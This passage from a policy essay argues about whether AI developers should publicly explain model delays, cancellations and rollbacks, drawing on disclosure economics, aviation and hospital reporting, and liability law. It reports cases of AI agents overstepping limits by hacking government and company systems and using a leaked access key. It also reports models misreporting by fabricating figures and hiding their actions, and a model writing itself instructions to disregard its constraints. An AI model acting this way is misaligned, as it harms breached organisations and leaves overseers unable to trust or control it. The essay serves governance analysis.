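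Several other kinds of evidence would help:

- **Independent tests.** If an outside evaluator finds the same danger, the company didn't invent it, though it may still enjoy the attention.
- **Dated records.** A passing score that the company set before testing, and a decision it took before planning any announcement, would suggest that the test drove the decision.
- **Dull explanations.** A company that also reports delays caused by weak performance or a shortage of chips is more believable when it reports a dangerous one.
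- **What happens when a rival launches.** A developer that drops its restriction the following week, without having fixed anything, probably didn't think the danger was very serious.

A decision can pass all four tests and still be good publicity, and Amodei's strategy of setting an example for competitors depends on publicity. The company's motive matters less if it publishes a test result that others can check.

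## Would a duty to explain discourage caution?

A duty to publish the reasons for a delay would make delaying more burdensome, so an undecided developer might release a model it has doubts about to avoid explaining a delay. The duty may also be unnecessary. Economists have a well-known argument that companies can be expected to explain themselves voluntarily, because silence makes people assume the worst.

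### Why silence should look bad

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981. Suppose every company knows the quality of its own product, on a scale from 0 to 100, and can prove it at no cost. The company that scores 100 publishes its score. Buyers now know that any silent company scores less than 100, so the company that scores 99 publishes too, and so on down the scale until, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) puts it, all the firms disclose. Economists call this unravelling. Harbaugh and To (2005) note that it applies even to companies with mediocre or bad news, since buyers would otherwise suspect something worse.

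AI developers often don't behave this way. One reason is that the result depends on disclosure being truthful and costless, as Suijs points out, and an explanation of a cancelled model may be neither. Another is that buyers have to know there is something to disclose. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) explains why managers keep quiet about news that would move their company's share price, and his explanation depends on outsiders not knowing whether the managers have any.

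Take 100 companies, each with a 50% chance of having news. The news is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 100, and it is what the company is worth. A company without news is worth 50 on average and can't prove that it has nothing to report. Outsiders therefore value every silent company at the average of all the silent ones. A company with news publishes it only if the number is higher than that average, so the cut-off *t* has to equal the average. If *p* is the chance of having news:

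*t* = [(1 − *p*) × 50 + *p* × (*t*/100) × (*t*/2)] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *p* × (*t*/100)]

which works out as:

*t* = 100 × √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*))

When *p* is 0.5, the cut-off is about 41. Out of 100 companies, about 50 have no news and about 21 are hiding numbers below 41, which average about 21. These 71 silent companies are worth about 41 on average. A company whose number is 30 does better by staying silent, because outsiders may mistake it for one with nothing to report.

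If *p* is 0.9, the cut-off drops to about 24. Only 10 of the 100 companies have no news, so silence looks much more suspicious and the company with a 30 would publish. At 0.99 the cut-off is about 9, and if every company is sure to have news, the unravelling is complete.

Dye, in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, analysed a version in which some investors find out whether the company has news. The more likely they are to find out, the lower the cut-off.

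The news an AI developer hides might be that a model failed its tests. Outsiders who don't know that a release was planned, as with OpenAI's Operator, can't tell whether a developer has quietly delayed or cancelled one or has nothing to report. If developers had to disclose planned releases, as drug companies do with trials, it would be harder for them to stay silent about a delay or cancellation.

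Developers may have reasons not to explain a delay. Meta had announced Behemoth and gave no reason when it was late. One possible explanation, suggested by the CLS Blue Sky post, is that a company may stay quiet because it doesn't know what its audience wants to hear. News of a safety delay might please a regulator and annoy a customer. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011) point out that a manager deciding whether to publish news also has to consider what else may turn up later. A developer whose model fails a test in September may prefer to wait until November, when it can announce the failure and the fix together.

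### When explaining makes delay more expensive

Suppose a developer loses 100 if it releases a flawed model that then fails, and 10 if it delays the model to fix it. (All the numbers here are invented.) If the model has a 12% chance of failure, the developer loses 12 on average by releasing it, so it delays. In general, it delays whenever the chance of failure is above 10%.

Suppose the law requires an explanation of every delay, and that this costs the developer another 3 in embarrassment, lost customers and legal fees. Delaying then costs 13, so the developer releases the model with the 12% chance of failure. If the law also requires an equally costly explanation from a developer that releases a model with known faults, both options cost 3 more and the developer goes back to delaying.

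| Duty to explain | Cost of delay | Average cost of release | Developer delays if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 × chance of failure | 10% |
| Delays only | 13 | 100 × chance of failure | 13% |
| Delays, and releases with known faults | 13 | 100 × chance of failure + 3 | 10% |

So this is a good objection to a duty that covers only delays. The American state laws instead favor caution, because they require a report when a developer releases a model but not when it cancels one. If that report costs 3, a developer would cancel a model with more than a 7% chance of failure. Adding a duty to explain cancellations would raise this threshold to 10% and remove the small advantage that caution now has.

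This arithmetic leaves out several factors, which don't all favor the same conclusion. The developer's loss of 100 excludes harm to people who can't make the developer compensate them. If the total harm from a failure is 200 and the total loss from a delay is 10, the developer should delay whenever the chance of failure is above 5%. Its 10% threshold was already too high, so raising it to 13% is worse than the developer's own losses suggest.

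On the other hand, a developer that has disclosed a fault may lose more if the model later fails, because the people it harmed can prove that the company knew. If this raises the loss from a failure from 100 to 120, the developer in the last row of the table delays when the chance of failure is above about 8%, instead of 10%.

The cost of 3 for explaining a delay is a guess, and the real cost could be close to zero. Carmakers' recall reports suggest that writing an explanation takes little effort, so nearly all the cost comes from how customers, investors and courts react. If they reward a company for being careful, explaining could even make delay more attractive.

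Developers choose how hard to look for faults, and a duty to explain what they find may discourage them from looking. In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) showed that a duty to disclose helps consumers by telling them whatever the company knows, but may also lead the company to try to know less. Under voluntary disclosure, the company can investigate freely because it can keep quiet about a bad result. They concluded that voluntary disclosure could therefore leave society better off.

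A duty to explain "known faults" could let developers avoid explaining faults they didn't test for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy when it released the flattering GPT-4o update, so it could have said that it knew of no such fault. A duty like this needs a list of tests that the developer can't skip. The state laws partly address this by making large developers follow their own safety frameworks, but a developer can still write a framework with fewer tests.

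Nobody has compared AI developers that had a duty to explain delays with similar ones that didn't. The closest evidence comes from aviation and hospitals, where people have worried for decades that openness about mistakes would be punished.

### How aviation separates mistakes from accidents

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar clearance and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. According to AOPA's guide for pilots, *NASA ASRS Reports*, the crash investigation revealed this lack of sharing, which led to the creation of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

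Pilots, controllers, mechanics and anyone else can report a hazard or a mistake in confidence through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation, but the reports go to NASA, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes as a third party. NASA removes identifying details before sharing a report. A regulation forbids the FAA to use these reports in enforcement, with an exception for accidents and crimes (NASA, 2021).

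Reporting also protects a pilot if the FAA learns of the mistake another way. Suppose a pilot strays into restricted airspace, files a report within the ten-day limit, and then hears from the FAA, which saw the aircraft on radar. The FAA can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension. *FAA Updates Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, a note from the law firm Shackelford, explains that the waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident.

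AOPA says pilots often file reports to get this waiver, so the protection clearly brings in some reports, but it is harder to say how many pilots would file without it. ASRS's contribution to safety is also hard to isolate, because aircraft and training have improved a great deal since the 1970s.

After an accident, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency, investigates and publishes its findings, including the probable cause, whether or not the airline agrees. The NTSB can't fine anyone. The airline stays liable, but federal law bars people from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can use facts that its investigators collected.

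In December 2025 the nonprofit Future Society called for a national database of AI incidents, and Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) compared it to the FAA's tracking of aviation incidents. The Hugging Face breach would count as an accident in such a system because the models broke into another company, but the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra was at most a near miss. Since aviation near misses can be reported confidentially, the comparison supports a confidential report about a cancelled model more clearly than a public one.

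Confidentiality would be harder to preserve, though. NASA can hide one pilot among several hundred thousand. With only a handful of leading AI developers, readers could often guess which company had written an anonymous report. ASRS also mainly protects individuals, so the nearest equivalent would protect an engineer who reported that colleagues had skipped a test, not the company that employed them. (The FAA has a separate programme for airlines that report and correct their own violations.)

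### What happened when hospitals admitted mistakes

*Disclosure following a medical error* lists shame, loss of trust and fear of lawsuits among the reasons that doctors and nurses don't tell patients about errors. Some hospitals have tried telling patients anyway.

In 1999, Kraman and Hamm published the first well-known report, which described a veterans' hospital in Lexington, Kentucky, that told patients about its mistakes and offered compensation. Its liability payments were moderate compared with those of 35 similar hospitals. McDonald writes in *Shattering the wall of silence* that hospitals in California, Illinois and Michigan then reduced their liability in similar ways, and calls the evidence "clear".

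Evidence from hospitals that disclose medical errors is encouraging but not clear-cut. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) studied the University of Michigan's hospitals before and after they adopted a disclosure programme. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. But the study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of the period.

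Kachalia and colleagues (2018) used a better design, comparing trends at four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a programme with trends at similar hospitals that hadn't. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, and none did worse. The review *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims* covers five studies of such programmes. Three found fewer claims, lower costs and faster handling, and one had mixed results on all three measures.

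These hospitals all volunteered, so they may have been unusually well run or confident. Pennsylvania is the better comparison for a legal duty because it has required hospitals since 2002 to tell patients in writing about serious events. *Breaking the Silence* describes a study which found that the number of claims per 1,000 admissions didn't change. Settlements were much larger in the cases that hospitals had disclosed, especially for severe injuries. Disclosure may have helped patients win more, or hospitals may have been more likely to disclose the worst cases.

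If AI is similar to medicine, developers' lawyers probably overestimate how many lawsuits an explanation would cause. But it may not be, because a hospital tells one patient about one mistake, often with an apology and an offer of money, while a developer tells millions of users at once. The studies measured only lawsuits, so they don't show whether a surgeon who has to disclose a cancelled operation becomes more willing to operate, which would be the medical version of the objection.

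Disclosure also takes more than a rule. Benjamin and Gallagher (2026), in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, write that hospitals still find disclosure difficult to do reliably after 25 years of trying. Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, think these programmes work better when safety staff run the investigation and aim to prevent the next injury, without waiting for a lawsuit to finish. They advocate these programmes, but their point seems right for AI too, because an explanation written to win a court case is unlikely to help an engineer.

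### Should legal protection come with the duty?

Within about five weeks, the US government threatened AI developers and then offered them protection. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that form failed to load, the model found the real one. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that Anthropic had itself reported the submissions to the government.

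On October 9, the White House's AI task force responded that companies "must immediately disclose" incidents and that it would not tolerate late notice (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Other developers could easily have concluded that it was safest not to look for incidents.

By November 12, the task force was recommending the opposite approach. An unnamed official said it had urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, possibly longer, because the threat of penalties was discouraging companies from sharing information. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), which reports this, describes an incentive for AI companies. But the Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), refers to critical infrastructure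 providers, which are more likely to be the victims. The difference matters a great deal because protecting a hospital that reports an attack is much less controversial than protecting the developer whose model attacked it.

A 2015 law already gives some protection to companies that share information about cyber threats. Faegre Drinker (2026) warned clients in September that the law's expiry could change the risk of disclosing a vulnerability. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* that the law was still in force in November but due to expire in December.

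The earlier numbers support legal protection. If most of the cost of 3 comes from lawyers' fears, removing that cost would return the threshold for delay to 10%. ARI's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes a broader bargain in which companies get immunity in exchange for audits and transparency. In principle, a company that can't be sued has no legal reason to hide anything.

But immunity for the harm itself would also reduce what the developer loses from a failure. Suppose that lawsuits and fines account for half of its loss of 100. If it can escape them by publishing an explanation, it loses only 50 from a failure, so it delays only when the chance of failure is above 20%. This would reduce caution much more than the duty to explain would have.

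Immunity for the developer would also usually leave the person harmed to bear the losses. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a version of this argument in September when he refused to give AI companies a "liability shield". Pringle (2026) reported in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* that he called the idea "good business for them, bad business for the American people".

Nobody knows how much liability Congress would be waiving, either. Eastland's October article quotes a researcher who said it was "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. Some legislators want to make these companies more liable. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would create civil and criminal liability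 for hacking by AI agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

More liability could make a duty to explain less important. Polinsky and Shavell found that if a company must pay for all the harm its product causes, careless or not, it no longer matters to the company whether consumers know the risks, because consumers who will be compensated anyway are willing to pay the same price. But compensation is of limited use to people who die from the harm. The argument also requires that victims can identify the cause and that the company can afford to pay, neither of which is certain with AI.

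Experience also suggests that developers won't report everything voluntarily. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* cites two incidents from May and June 2026 that became public only later, one involving the software service RubyGems and the other an Australian government health portal. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called voluntary reports "insufficient" and asked for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate.

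A narrower option is to bar the use of a developer's explanation as evidence in lawsuits, as the law does with NTSB reports. People harmed by a model could still sue over the developer's conduct. This would reduce the legal risk of explaining without much reducing what developers owe for failures. The protection should exclude explanations that are false or leave out the main fault, or a company like Cruise could use it to shield a misleading account.

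Even this may not reassure developers much. Many American states stop patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) found that these laws increased the risk of a malpractice lawsuit for doctors who don't regularly perform surgery. A likely reason is that apologies alert patients to mistakes they wouldn't otherwise have noticed, and those patients can then look for other evidence. An explanation of a rollback could likewise alert ChatGPT users to a problem they had missed. That would be bad for OpenAI, but it would help users with a genuine claim.

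Legal protection could also depend on explaining a delay first. An amendment proposed by Representative Bob Latta in June 2026 would protect companies that coordinate a delay for security reasons, but only if they first tell the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission in writing what the risk is and how far the restriction would go (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Officials could then compare the stated risk with what the companies did, but the amendment wouldn't require the companies to notify the public.

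## What should an explanation contain, and who could check it?

Representative Latta's amendment would have companies explain a coordinated delay to officials but not to the public. Others would leave explanations up to developers, require public explanations, or let governments decide on releases. Under any of these approaches, someone must be able to check whether the explanation is true and complete.

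### Four views on who should explain

In the United States, developers mostly decide what to say about a model they have held back. The best argument for this is that they know their models better than anyone and can publish details that regulators would not have thought to require. Anthropic, for example, published the faulty instruction in its Claude Code postmortem. Developers may also test more thoroughly if they can keep a bad result private.

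OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is a good example of a voluntary scheme. The company published it on September 16, 2026, along with reports of six cases, all involving unreleased research models or training runs (Constantin, 2026, *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*). In one, an internal model answering questions about earnings searched public code for leaked access keys and used one. When it still couldn't find the figures, it made them up. In another, a model added unauthorised instructions to the summaries it wrote for itself during long tasks, including instructions to disregard its constraints. OpenAI found 27 summaries with unauthorised instructions. The American state laws would probably not have required the company to publish any of this.

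One argument for a public duty to explain is that a model can harm people who never use it and who have no other way to learn what its developer knows. Voters and legislators also have to decide how fast AI should develop. OpenAI wrote in its framework that such decisions need "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". OpenAI was introducing a voluntary scheme, but its argument supports a compulsory one at least as well, because a company that chooses which evidence to publish can influence the decision.

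Under a third approach, developers would report in confidence and a regulator would publish summaries. California, New York and Illinois have adopted a limited version of this for incidents. An engineer can describe a near miss more frankly to a regulator than in a blog post that rivals, attackers and plaintiffs' lawyers will read. A regulator that hears from every developer can also notice when several of their models have the same fault. But the public depends on what the regulator chooses to publish, and customers can't learn from an annual total which model to stop using.

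Jackson wants governments to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Jackson thought OpenAI was right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but found it "incredibly worrying" that the company made the decision. Every developer makes more money if it has the best model on the market, so one careful decision doesn't guarantee that the company's next one will be careful, or that a competitor's will. If Jackson is right, a public explanation comes too late to help much, because a company with a financial interest has already made the decision.

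In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for regulation "led by governments and not by AI companies" that would also ensure clear communication with the public. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford, also quoted there, welcomed the cancellation but said such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez asked for independent oversight and a way to find out how the company had made its decision.

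Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it peculiar that people debate the matter, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. This is a good argument for holding back a bad model, but it doesn't settle who should decide. American carmakers certify their own cars, while European carmakers need government approval before selling theirs.

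Government control of releases would also have missed some of the worst incidents of 2026, because the models that broke into other organisations' systems during training and testing were not on sale. Officials may explain their decisions even less than companies do, as happened with the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. A law that gave officials control of releases would need to make them publish their reasons too.

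A developer could combine these approaches by publishing a short explanation and sending the details to a regulator, whether or not the regulator could block a release.

### OpenAI's email to Services Australia

An AI agent's hack of an Australian government website gives good reason to doubt that voluntary disclosure is enough. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that in June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then hacked a website with statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent retrieved some data that wasn't public. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the site, that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

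Emails and text messages released in parliament, together with the timeline in Hashim (2026), *Hacking is the least worrying part of OpenAI’s Australia incident*, show how long it took for the news to get out:

- **June 18 (June 19 in Australia):** The agent broke into the site.
- **August 12:** By this date, OpenAI's security team had documented the break-in. It had been reviewing billions of earlier runs since the Hugging Face breach.
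- **September 1:** Sam Altman met Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, and apparently didn't mention it.
- **September 10:** OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public.
- **September 14:** Another OpenAI executive met senior officials, apparently also without mentioning it.
- **September 16:** OpenAI published its misalignment framework, which "favors disclosure even when significance is uncertain". None of the six reports was about Australia.
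- **September 22:** OpenAI and Australian officials had their first technical discussion of the break-in.
- **September 23:** Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public.

The Australian government was slow too. Services Australia's staff checked the inbox once a day and got to the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Albanese's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it. But OpenAI had known about the problem for at least 29 days before it wrote, and the agency couldn't fix the problem during that time because it was unaware of it.

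OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and admitted that it should have handled its response better. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the company said it had wanted to finish investigating before sending the agencies a full report, but conceded it should have passed on its early findings. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to speak to a parliamentary inquiry on October 6. He said the company had introduced new measures to prevent a repeat, according to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

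Albanese had complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell his government. After the apology, he said the company had been constructive and open since the breach became known, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). Within days, OpenAI disclosed a hack of another Australian agency (ABC News, *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia*, 2026).

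OpenAI understandably wanted to finish its investigation first, since early findings are often wrong. But a two-line message in August would have been enough for Services Australia to start looking for the hole.

OpenAI's decision to leave Australia out of its public reports on September 16 is easier to defend. Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability only the day before, and a public report could have shown other hackers where to look. The released messages show that government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. A company may have to tell a victim immediately and the public later, so a single deadline for both would be a mistake.

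Like OpenAI, Google has kept quiet. Hashim writes that Google discovered in July that its models had hacked other companies in May, but didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. Both cases involve break-ins, which embarrass a company more than a cautious decision to cancel a model does. They therefore more directly support a duty to notify victims than a duty to explain cancellations.

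### What published proposals would require

*Deployment Corrections* (2023) mainly covers what to do when a model already in use turns out to be dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that the developer immediately alert government agencies and other developers, then notify customers, starting with those in safety-critical work. Afterwards, the developer would review the root cause and why its earlier risk assessment missed it, and might invite outsiders to check that the review was accurate.

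One of their scenarios shows how much of this a company must prepare in advance. A model working on an antiviral drug hijacks other users' requests to get more computing power. Its answers to those users stop making sense, and when more than 3% of responses are unsatisfactory, an automatic limit cuts off most customers. The chief executive is asleep, so the night security team follows its written instructions, shuts the model down completely and calls its government contacts. The company later emails the affected customers and shares the details with other developers.

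They also advise developers to include an exception for emergencies in customer contracts. Otherwise, a developer that has promised a service will be available 99.9% of the time (an invented figure) may feel pressure to restore a dangerous model.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a confidential reporting system that covers models from training onwards. Governments would receive everything, including information about current and planned training runs. Other developers and selected independent experts would receive only the information about risks and safeguards, including test results, incidents, near misses and occasions when a company's procedures failed or it didn't follow them.

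Developers would receive other developers' reports only if they submitted their own. They could hide their names from competitors but not from the government. They might also pay a deposit when they joined and get it back in instalments for taking part in good faith.

A confidential system like this also needs a competent recipient. Kolt and colleagues want government bodies that can protect sensitive information, understand it, act on it and stay impartial, which requires more than an inbox that staff check once a day.

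| Proposal | What developers disclose | To whom | When | Would it cover a cancelled model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues, 2023 | The incident, the restriction and later the root cause | Governments, other developers and customers | Immediately for governments and other developers, then customers | No, only models in use |
| Kolt and colleagues, 2024 | Training plans, test results, incidents, near misses and safeguards | Governments, with parts going to participating developers and experts | Left open | Its test results, but not necessarily the decision |
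| OpenAI's framework, 2026 | Cases where its models behaved in unintended ways | Everyone | Soon after OpenAI observes the behaviour | Its behaviour, if OpenAI chose to report it |

Kolt and colleagues discuss making reports due either a certain number of days before or after deployment, or when a model reaches a certain level of capability or risk. A deadline tied to deployment would never have arrived for a cancelled model like GPT-6.1 Astra.

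More recent proposals have focused on incidents. The Future Society's national database and California's plan for wider incident reporting would give officials more information about models that cause trouble, but neither is designed to explain why a company held a model back. A short public form could provide that explanation.

### Who could check the answers?

Embedded evaluators are in the best position to notice what a company has left out of its explanation, because they have employee-like access. An embedded evaluator at OpenAI in April 2025 could have seen the Slack channel where staff discussed sycophancy before the company released the flattering GPT-4o update.

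Amodei points out that Anthropic committed to having such evaluators without any law requiring it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that six METR employees had this kind of access. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced its arrangements a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

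These limits could matter a great deal for a cancelled model. If the agreed scope covers only models that are about to launch, the evaluators might never see the one that failed. A developer could also redact a test score as confidential and leave only the statement that the model did badly. It would help if every published report marked each redaction and gave the reason for it.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. METR has one advantage, since bank examiners' findings are normally confidential. But a bank must by law admit its examiners, while Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement. Barez also worries that companies could use outside evaluators to shape regulation for their own benefit.

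Auditors usually examine records afterward, so they are well placed to check dates, for example to see whether a company set its passing score before it saw the results. The White House accord and the Illinois law will both bring in more auditors, but they may have nothing to report if a company followed its own framework when it cancelled a release.

Government testers can run a model themselves. The UK AI Security Institute did this with GPT-6 Astra and published the unauthorised attacks it observed. But the model often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, so a developer could argue that it would behave differently in real life. Jackson reports that Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing, said on social media that the behaviour was still concerning, partly because the model also attacked "targets it stated were real". The institute could run these tests because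 it had access to the model, but a developer that cancels a model may never give the government a copy.

Outsiders can sometimes check an explanation without the developer's help. Transluce found signs that OpenAI agents had been trying to hack websites as early as March 6, months before the incidents that were already public. But a model that never reaches the internet leaves no such traces.

Employees may know things that the company doesn't show to evaluators or auditors, but they risk their careers by reporting them, and California's protections don't cover reports to journalists. Specific public statements would make false claims easier to report. If a company publishes a score of 10% and an employee knows it was 40%, the employee can tell the state attorney general exactly what is wrong. It is much harder to contradict a statement that a model "didn't quite meet the bar".

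### A one-page explanation form

The form should apply rarely enough that people still read it. A model would be covered only if people outside the company can use it, the developer has set a release date, or staff outside the team that built it rely on it for their work. The developer would then have to fill in the form if:

- it delays, cancels or limits the release after the model misses a passing score or reaches a danger threshold in the company's safety framework;
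- it withdraws the model, rolls it back or urgently patches it because of how it behaved; or
- a government asks for or orders any of these changes.

This includes GPT-6.1 Astra, the flattering GPT-4o update, the o4-mini rollback and the government's restriction of GPT-5.6. It leaves out the GPT-4o candidates that OpenAI rejected before launch, planned version replacements, and launches that are late only because the model isn't good enough yet. The Hugging Face and Australian break-ins would need incident reports instead.

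A developer could try to avoid the form by setting no passing scores or never writing down a release date. An auditor could check the developer's launch plans, but the form would still work only alongside a list of required tests.

The developer would publish the form within five working days of its decision, the same limit carmakers have for reporting a defect. It could leave some answers blank at first, as long as it gave a date for filling them in. OpenAI might have written to Services Australia sooner if it had been in the habit of sending incomplete reports. The developer could also withhold answers that might help an attacker until the danger had passed.

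Three items on the form come from the scientists' reactions to GPT-6.1 Astra. Barez noted that OpenAI hadn't publicly stated what it meant by staying within "scope and authorisation", so the developer should define its terms. Barez also warned that a developer can train a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem without fixing the underlying cause. The developer should therefore provide evidence from other tests. Baronchelli pointed out that groups of agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, so the developer should say whether it tested single agents or groups.

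The table shows the form filled in from press reports of OpenAI's statements and from later public information. "Blank" means that these sources contain no answer.

| Question | Answer for GPT-6.1 Astra | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Which model is this, and what did you decide? | GPT-6.1 Astra. Cancelled before its planned release in October 2026 | Anyone |
| 2. When did you decide, and who approved it? | **Blank.** OpenAI confirmed the decision on September 28 | Auditor |
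| 3. Who had used the model? | No customers. Use by staff: **blank** | Auditor, from access logs |
| 4. What kinds of reason did you have? | Safety. Whether cost or timing also played a part: **blank** | Embedded evaluator or employee |
| 5. What was the fault, in plain language? | It went beyond its assignment without permission and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done | Embedded evaluator |
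| 6. How do you define the terms you used? | **Blank** | Anyone, once published |
| 7. Which tests did it fail, with what scores, and did they involve one agent or several? | It did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. Their names, the scores and the number of agents: **blank** | Embedded evaluator or government tester |
| 8. What were the passing scores, and when did you set them? | **Blank** | Auditor, from dated records |
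| 9. What do you think caused the fault? | The model had become more persistent in completing its tasks | Embedded evaluator |
| 10. Did the model affect anyone outside the company, and have you told them? | **Blank.** It is unclear whether the outside services it used were real | Owners of those services |
| 11. Do models on sale have the same fault, and what should their users do? | **Blank** | Government tester |
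| 12. What must change before release, and which new tests will show that it has? | OpenAI would keep the base model and work on its failings. The conditions and the tests: **blank** | Embedded evaluator |
| 13. Which outsiders checked these answers, and what could they see? | **Blank** | The outsiders named |
| 14. What are you withholding, why, and until when? | **Blank** | Regulator |

Eleven of the 14 answers are partly or completely blank. OpenAI described the faults fairly well, but it left out most of the dates, numbers and names that would let someone else check the description. Baronchelli said the information released didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. The scores would help show this, but not fully.

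OpenAI could probably have filled in several of the blanks in an afternoon, since it must know when it made the decision and which tests the model failed. Question 11 would take longer because it might require new tests of the models on sale. The answer to question 10 may be that the model affected nobody. OpenAI would still have to write that down, and the owner of any website the model had broken into could then show that the answer was wrong.
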